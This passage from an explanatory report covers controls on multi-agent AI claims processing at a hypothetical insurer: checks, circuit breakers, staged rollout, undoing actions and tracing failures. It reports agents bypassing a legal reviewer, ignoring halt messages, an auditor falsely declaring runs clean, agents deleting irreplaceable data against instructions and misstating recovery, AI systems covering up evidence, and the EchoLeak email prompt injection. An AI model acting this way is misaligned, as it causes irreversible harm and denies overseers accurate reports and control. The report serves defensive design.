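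A final check can compare the result with the customer's or company's original request. It is meant to catch failures in which each step agrees with the one before, as in the burst pipe claim. A reviewer who read the customer's own message would see from the word "maybe" that the repair cost was a guess.

The check requires an agent or a person to read every message again, and it works poorly if other agents' conclusions influence the reviewer. Ma and colleagues added a checker to the workflow in which a vice-president blamed an outside vendor, and this checker never received the accusation. It compared the proposed cause with trusted records, and the software stored an official finding only if the checker authorized it.

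Checks can also fail by stopping good work. In the first tests of this repair, the check sometimes blocked well-supported findings, so the agents couldn't finish their reports. A revised version let them complete all 20.

### Varied models and a way to raise concerns

Running the review agent on a different model from the assessment agent may catch mistakes that only one model makes, but it means testing two sets of instructions. The gain is often small because models share many errors. The AI Village's agents came from several companies, but the invented mailing list still spread among them.

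A better reason to use several models may be that none was safest in all five workflows that Ma and colleagues tested. A model's safety rank in one workflow only weakly predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.36. Some workflows had few runs per model, which could lower the correlations by chance, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would usually have left them higher. An insurer should therefore test each model in the role it will fill.

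Agents also need a way to tell a person that something looks wrong. This would help when an agent has a doubt but no field to record it in. Providing a way isn't enough, since none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is known to have alerted a human. Requiring agents to ask helps only a little. In one version of the discount workflow, agents had to contact the approver, and they did so in 29 of 30 runs. They still sent seven wrong emails, compared with nine in the basic version, partly because the approver's answer didn't always correct the records that other agents were using.

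A useful route for raising concerns would therefore hold the claim until someone answers, and put the answer where every agent will read it. It would also need to be selective, because if five agents each raise a needless concern about 1% of 600 daily claims, the supervisor gets 30 reports a day, more than the 25 claims she already reviews.

### How well the repairs worked

Ma and colleagues used AI agents to make their repairs. An auditor agent read the logs of a failed run and located the fault, a second agent changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran each repaired workflow 20 times on new cases.

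| Workflow | Repair | Runs with the targeted failure | Evidence that the work still got done | Runs with other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Check the customer's total before each payment | 0 of 20 | None beyond totals staying within the cap | 9 |
| Incident report | Check the evidence before recording a cause | 0 of 20 | All 20 reports finished with the revised check | 8 |
| Discount | Stricter check before the email goes out | 3 of 20 | All 20 emails sent | 12 |
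| Private details | Attach the requester's permissions | 0 of 20 | All 20 answers passed a keyword test | 1 |
| Contract review | Require evidence of a legal review | 0 of 20 | All 20 contracts went to a higher level | 0 |

Overall, the targeted failures occurred in 3 of 100 runs, far below the original rates. This is good evidence that such failures can be fixed, but weaker evidence that any one repair is reliable. A repair with no failures in twenty runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%. Every contract in the test was defective, so a check that blocked all contracts would have scored just as well.

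All 100 runs also used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before any repair, it was one of the two models that broke the compensation cap least often. Software now enforces the cap, so it should hold with any model. Repairs that rely on an agent to follow an instruction or judge evidence might work less well with a weaker model.

The three remaining failures were all in the discount workflow, where an old summary could overwrite a real approval or an early document could overstate an approval. Software still couldn't check the email against a single, up-to-date record of the decision, because the company didn't have one.

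The auditor's 30 further findings are a reason not to judge a repair only by the failure it targets. The researchers classed 14 as related risks and 14 as operational failures, such as the blocked reports. For the other two, they couldn't establish any real harm. The repairs didn't necessarily cause these problems, because the auditor had also reported other problems in the original workflows, in 33 of 56 runs that were free of the targeted failure.

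### Fixed rules and AI reviewers

Ordinary software is the better choice when a rule depends on facts already in the records, such as a customer's total payments, because it gives the same answer every time and a persuasive email can't change that answer. But it takes a person or a language model to infer that a floor that has been soft since January was probably damaged before March.

AI reviewers are less predictable. Ma and colleagues had several models audit 44 runs known to contain a targeted failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro reported problems in all 44, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning reported them in only 18. According to its logs, Grok started an inspection and declared the run clean before the results came back. A company that saw only Grok's verdicts would not have known about the failures in the other 26 runs.

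Requiring an AI reviewer to cite evidence makes its findings easier to check. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to cite the exact steps behind each finding, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that software could trace to the log. When it was only asked to write an audit, 42 of 87 did. A finding with a traceable citation can still be wrong, but a person can look up the cited steps in a minute.

Fixed rules are also risky, because software applies a bad rule to every case. The English reactor's computer followed a fixed rule, and so did the agents that paid customers twice. Many limits are probably best enforced as in the repaired incident workflow, where a model judges the evidence and ordinary software blocks the action until the judgment is recorded. The insurer could use this arrangement for the date of damage, with a reviewer that must quote the customer's words.

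### What the controls cost in speed

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). They advise organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They recommend agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, with minimal permissions and human approval at set points (Digital Policy Alert, *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI*). In July, one of the six, the Australian Signals Directorate, added that organizations should set explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out on their own (ASD, 2026).

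Read strictly, this would rule out the claims department, which handles bank details and sends thousands of dollars at a time. A softer reading would let the agents prepare payments and have people release them. At three minutes for each of 600 claims, that would take

600 × 3 minutes = 1,800 minutes = 30 hours

a day, or nearly four full-time employees. The insurer might still save money compared with a fully human office, but customers would wait longer and the employees would soon be approving payments out of habit.

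Reid and colleagues describe a related problem. Risk assessors are used to approving a system after someone has listed everything it may do, and nobody can write that list for a flexible agent. Many projects therefore never get past the experimental stage, while others get approval only after the company has narrowed the agent's job until it can do little on its own. One alternative they raise is to have the agent submit each plan for approval.

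Most of the other controls would add little to the eleven minutes a claim takes. Software can check a running total or an empty field in well under a second, and even reading the customer's message again might add only a minute.

The discount experiment suggests that a well-chosen control can improve both safety and output. Telling agents to trust the less committal of two conflicting documents reduced wrong emails and raised the number of correct emails in 30 runs from 12 to 16. Removing the deadline reduced wrong emails by as much, but correct emails fell to eight because the agents sent fewer emails altogether.

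## Stopping a spreading failure and finding its cause

The insurer now requires a colleague to test new instructions, but the rule doesn't cover database updates. Suppose a technician installs an update at 9:00 on a Tuesday. It deletes the $500 deductible from a common type of policy, which costs the insurer about $20,000 an hour in overpayments. It also replaces some customers' email addresses with old ones, so messages about their claims go to former partners and employers.

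Reid and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail. How well the insurer handles Tuesday's failure therefore depends mostly on what it prepared beforehand.

### Where to set the limit

No agent reports an error, so a circuit breaker has to raise the first alarm. It needs a quantity to measure, a limit on that quantity, and the ability to stop the work. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop the firm's trading.

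Suppose the breaker watches total payments per hour. In a normal hour the department pays out $200,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, so about two-thirds of hours fall between $180,000 and $220,000. The missing deductible raises the average to $220,000. If hourly totals follow a bell curve and don't affect one another, three possible limits perform as follows:

| Hourly limit | False halts on normal days | Average time to stop the fault | Average loss |
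|---|---|---|---|
| $220,000 | More than one a day | 2 hours | $40,000 |
| $240,000 | One every 5 or 6 working days | 6 hours | $126,000 |
| $260,000 | One every 93 working days | 44 hours | $880,000 |

With the lowest limit, staff would soon learn to restart the department without looking for a fault. The highest limit would take longer to trigger than the 40 working hours it takes for the supervisor's weekly report to arrive.

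The insurer would do much better to count the payments made without subtracting a deductible. Some policies have no deductible, so perhaps four such payments an hour are normal. The fault raises that to 44. A limit of 12 an hour would cause a false halt about once in 450 working days, and it would stop Tuesday's fault in about 18 minutes, after roughly $6,000 in overpayments.

This works because the measure happens to fit the fault, and someone has to think of that measure in advance. It would never detect the misdirected letters. The insurer therefore needs several narrow limits and a broad one for faults nobody foresaw, and each limit adds some false halts.

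### What stock markets have tried

US stockbrokers must check orders before they reach the market. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The limits apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself. According to SEC guidance, brokers must also reject apparent mistakes, such as an order of an implausible size. The 2010 release adopting the rule gives the broker direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't loosen them to get an order through faster. For the same reason, no agent should be able to change the insurer's payment limits.

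The rule already existed when Knight's software ran out of control, so a rule alone isn't enough. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, still lists firms' failure to set reasonable limits among its findings.

Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to think. But investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes prices toward the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) studied it by comparing a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. With the breaker, prices swung more sharply and trading jumped near the limit, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions, though the breaker's overall effect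 on investors could be good or bad.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that China's market-wide trading halts of January 4 and 7, 2016 failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull toward those ceilings grew sixfold as the market index came within 3% of the level that triggers a general halt, but only a small group of stocks was involved.

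Halts may still be useful despite these results. Exchanges halt trading on days when investors are already panicking, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the halt. The design also matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows, again in a model, that a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects than one triggered by price.

The magnet effect is probably weaker for agents because they have no savings to protect. But an agent with a target for settling claims might hurry or split payments if its instructions mentioned the limit, much as the manager agent with a deadline bypassed the legal reviewer. The brokers' checks are a better model for the insurer because they block one bad order and let the others through.

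### Halting part of the department

At 9:18 the circuit breaker trips. The halt has to work without the agents' cooperation, since some agents on OpenAI's message board ignored one another's HOLD messages. The payment software should refuse new transfers and the mail server should hold outgoing letters, whatever the agents request. Both should keep recording what comes in, because if the halt also blocks the bank's receipts, nobody will know which transfers went through.

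The supervisor then has to isolate the fault. If the insurer has divided the department into four regional teams with separate databases and credentials, she can close the affected region and keep the other three running. But that doesn't help if the technician installed the update in all four regions at once.

A staged release avoids this by applying a change to a small share of the work first. At 5%, the update would have affected 30 claims on Tuesday and caused about 16 overpayments, for a loss of $8,000, compared with $160,000 if it had been applied to every claim and left in place all day. Someone still has to compare the 30 claims with the rest before extending the change. At 30 claims a day, a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would typically take more than a month to appear.

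### When nobody can take over

Holding payments for a few hours does little harm, but after a day or two some customers may be without heating or a place to sleep. Suppose 5% of the 600 daily claims are urgent, and a trained person needs 20 minutes to settle one from the customer's own message. The urgent claims alone would take

30 × 20 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

a day. The supervisor can't do that while she also deals with the fault. After a storm with 5,000 claims, the same share would take 83 hours, or more than ten people working all day. An insurer that has let its claims staff go can't rehire them by lunchtime.

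A fallback therefore requires people who still know how to settle a claim and have the authority to do it. They need their own logins, a way to pay customers without the payment agent, and a list of urgent claims they can produce without the manager agent. They also need practice. The ten claims a week that the supervisor could settle herself would keep only one person in practice, so the insurer should share such work among several employees or pay an outside firm to stay ready.

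If there is no fallback, managers will hesitate to order a halt while the losses grow, because they know it will hurt customers. But a fallback costs money even when nothing goes wrong, which makes it tempting to cut.

### What can be undone

By 10:00 the technician has identified the update and can restore the database from a copy saved at 8:55. That would bring back the deductibles and the correct email addresses. It would also erase the record of every payment made since 8:55, so when the agents restart, they would see those claims listed as unpaid and pay them again.

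Restoring a saved state changes the insurer's records but doesn't undo what has happened outside the company. The insurer needs to store its list of transfers and letters separately, so that the restoration doesn't erase it. Each payment should also carry a unique number so that the bank can reject a repeat.

| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in a record | Yes, along with any work based on it | Saved copies and a history of changes |
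| Transfer prepared but not sent | Yes | A delay before release |
| Payment sent | Sometimes, if the customer returns the money | Contact details and a policy on small sums |
| Valid claim refused | Partly, since the customer may already have borrowed money | A quick second review |
| Private details sent to the wrong person | No, it can only warn the customer | A delay on outgoing mail |
| Only copy of a file deleted | No | A holding folder in place of deletion |

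The insurer might write off the twelve overpayments, since pursuing $500 from each customer could take more staff time and goodwill than the money is worth. It also can't undo a disclosure once a former partner has read the letter. Actions this hard to undo should be delayed or approved by a person, even when they look routine.

An irreversible action can be hard to spot because the task may still succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The project got built, so the run counted as solved.

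No one should rely on an agent to say what can be reversed. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an unsigned collection of case files, records that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent then wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

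The obvious way to find the cause is to have a language model read the logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the baseline for this with 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts labeled the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The labeling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log.

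GPT-4o's best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave logs from the same collection to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps in a log by how likely each was to have caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 much longer failures and tested a method that checks whether an agent made an error itself or received it in its instructions. Rahman and colleagues had six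 leading models look for the first mistake in work by single agents.

| Test | Average steps per log | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, short logs | 9 | Up to 26% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 9 | 43–52% |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, long logs | 29 | Up to 14% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 29 | 25–39% |
| Duan and colleagues, planted errors | 6 | 91% |
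| Duan and colleagues, natural errors | 27 | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues, best model | About 30 | 27–32% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, best method | 156 | 24% |

Newer models are clearly better, but they still fail to find the exact step at fault in most long logs. The 91% is a misleading guide to real failures because those logs had about six steps each and the researchers had planted the errors. If the insurer tests a tracing tool on planted errors, the tool may do much worse on natural ones.

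People also find it hard to identify the cause of a failure. When two of the annotators for *LongRCA Bench* labeled the same failure, they chose the same step 40% of the time and the same role 66% of the time. If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved the task, choosing the decisive one is partly a matter of judgment.

Tracing tools are more dependable across many failures than on a single one. In one team's logs, all three of the methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested identified the agent that the experts blamed most often. The insurer could use such a tool to decide which agent's instructions to fix first, while treating its result on any single claim as a lead to investigate. Specialized training also helps. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models did.

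On Tuesday, even a perfect tool of this kind might mislead the insurer, because it has to pick a step in the agents' log. It would probably pick the step where the assessment agent treated a blank deductible as zero. The agent should have asked about the blank, but the deductible had disappeared before the claim reached any agent.

An experiment would identify the cause more reliably than reading the records. The insurer can run 20 of the morning's claims with the old database and with the new one, repeating each run several times because the agents' output varies. If the overpayments appear only with the new database, the update caused them. The insurer can do this only if it saved the original messages, the instructions and both versions of the database.

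### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what records to keep and sorts causes into three types: system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. Tuesday's failure had all three, and each needs a different repair: the software accepted a blank field, an update was faulty, and an agent read the blank as zero.

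One proposal is for incident reports to include the relevant parts of the activity log (with private details removed), the exact version of the model and system, and a description of the tools and what the agent could do with them. The companies involved should keep more than they publish, including every input and output, a history of changes, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. Public AI incident databases rarely contain this material because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

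*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Public notices described the flaw, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Complete logs are also a privacy risk, because the insurer's would contain bank details and photographs of people's homes. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, citing Anthropic's 30 days as an example. That seems too short for insurance, where a customer may take months to dispute a refusal. The logs also need protection from the agents. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued for treating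 the tools that record the systems' activity as critical to security.

Even a complete record of a harmful action may not explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers investigating worrying model behavior have mostly found benign explanations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Then, on July 28, 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious cases.

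According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wants them to ask which training produced the agent's behavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

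METR's own six-day investigation at OpenAI the following month fell well short of this. METR said in a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026) that OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope, so it couldn't judge whether they would work.

METR's proposal is for AI developers, and the insurer has no training data to search, but it can still put someone who didn't design the department in charge of the inquiry. A couple of days' work would probably be enough for $6,000 in overpayments and a few misdirected letters.

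### Starting again

Before reopening the department, the insurer should at least confirm the cause and remove the errors the fault left behind, but it can't wait for every question to be answered. If an assessment agent wrote in its memory file that this type of policy has no deductible, for example, it will keep overpaying even after the database is restored. If the insurer's price list updates automatically from paid claims, the list needs correcting too.

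The agents can then process some old claims whose correct results are known. If those go well, they can take 5% of new claims, with a person releasing the payments. The share can then rise gradually. Someone other than the technician should approve each increase, and the circuit breakers should stay on throughout.

If the department has been closed for a full day, 600 claims will be waiting. Forty extra assessment agents might clear them within an hour or two, but any remaining fault would spread through the backlog just as fast. At 20% above the normal rate, the department would need five days to catch up, so staff should keep settling urgent claims by hand until it has caught up.
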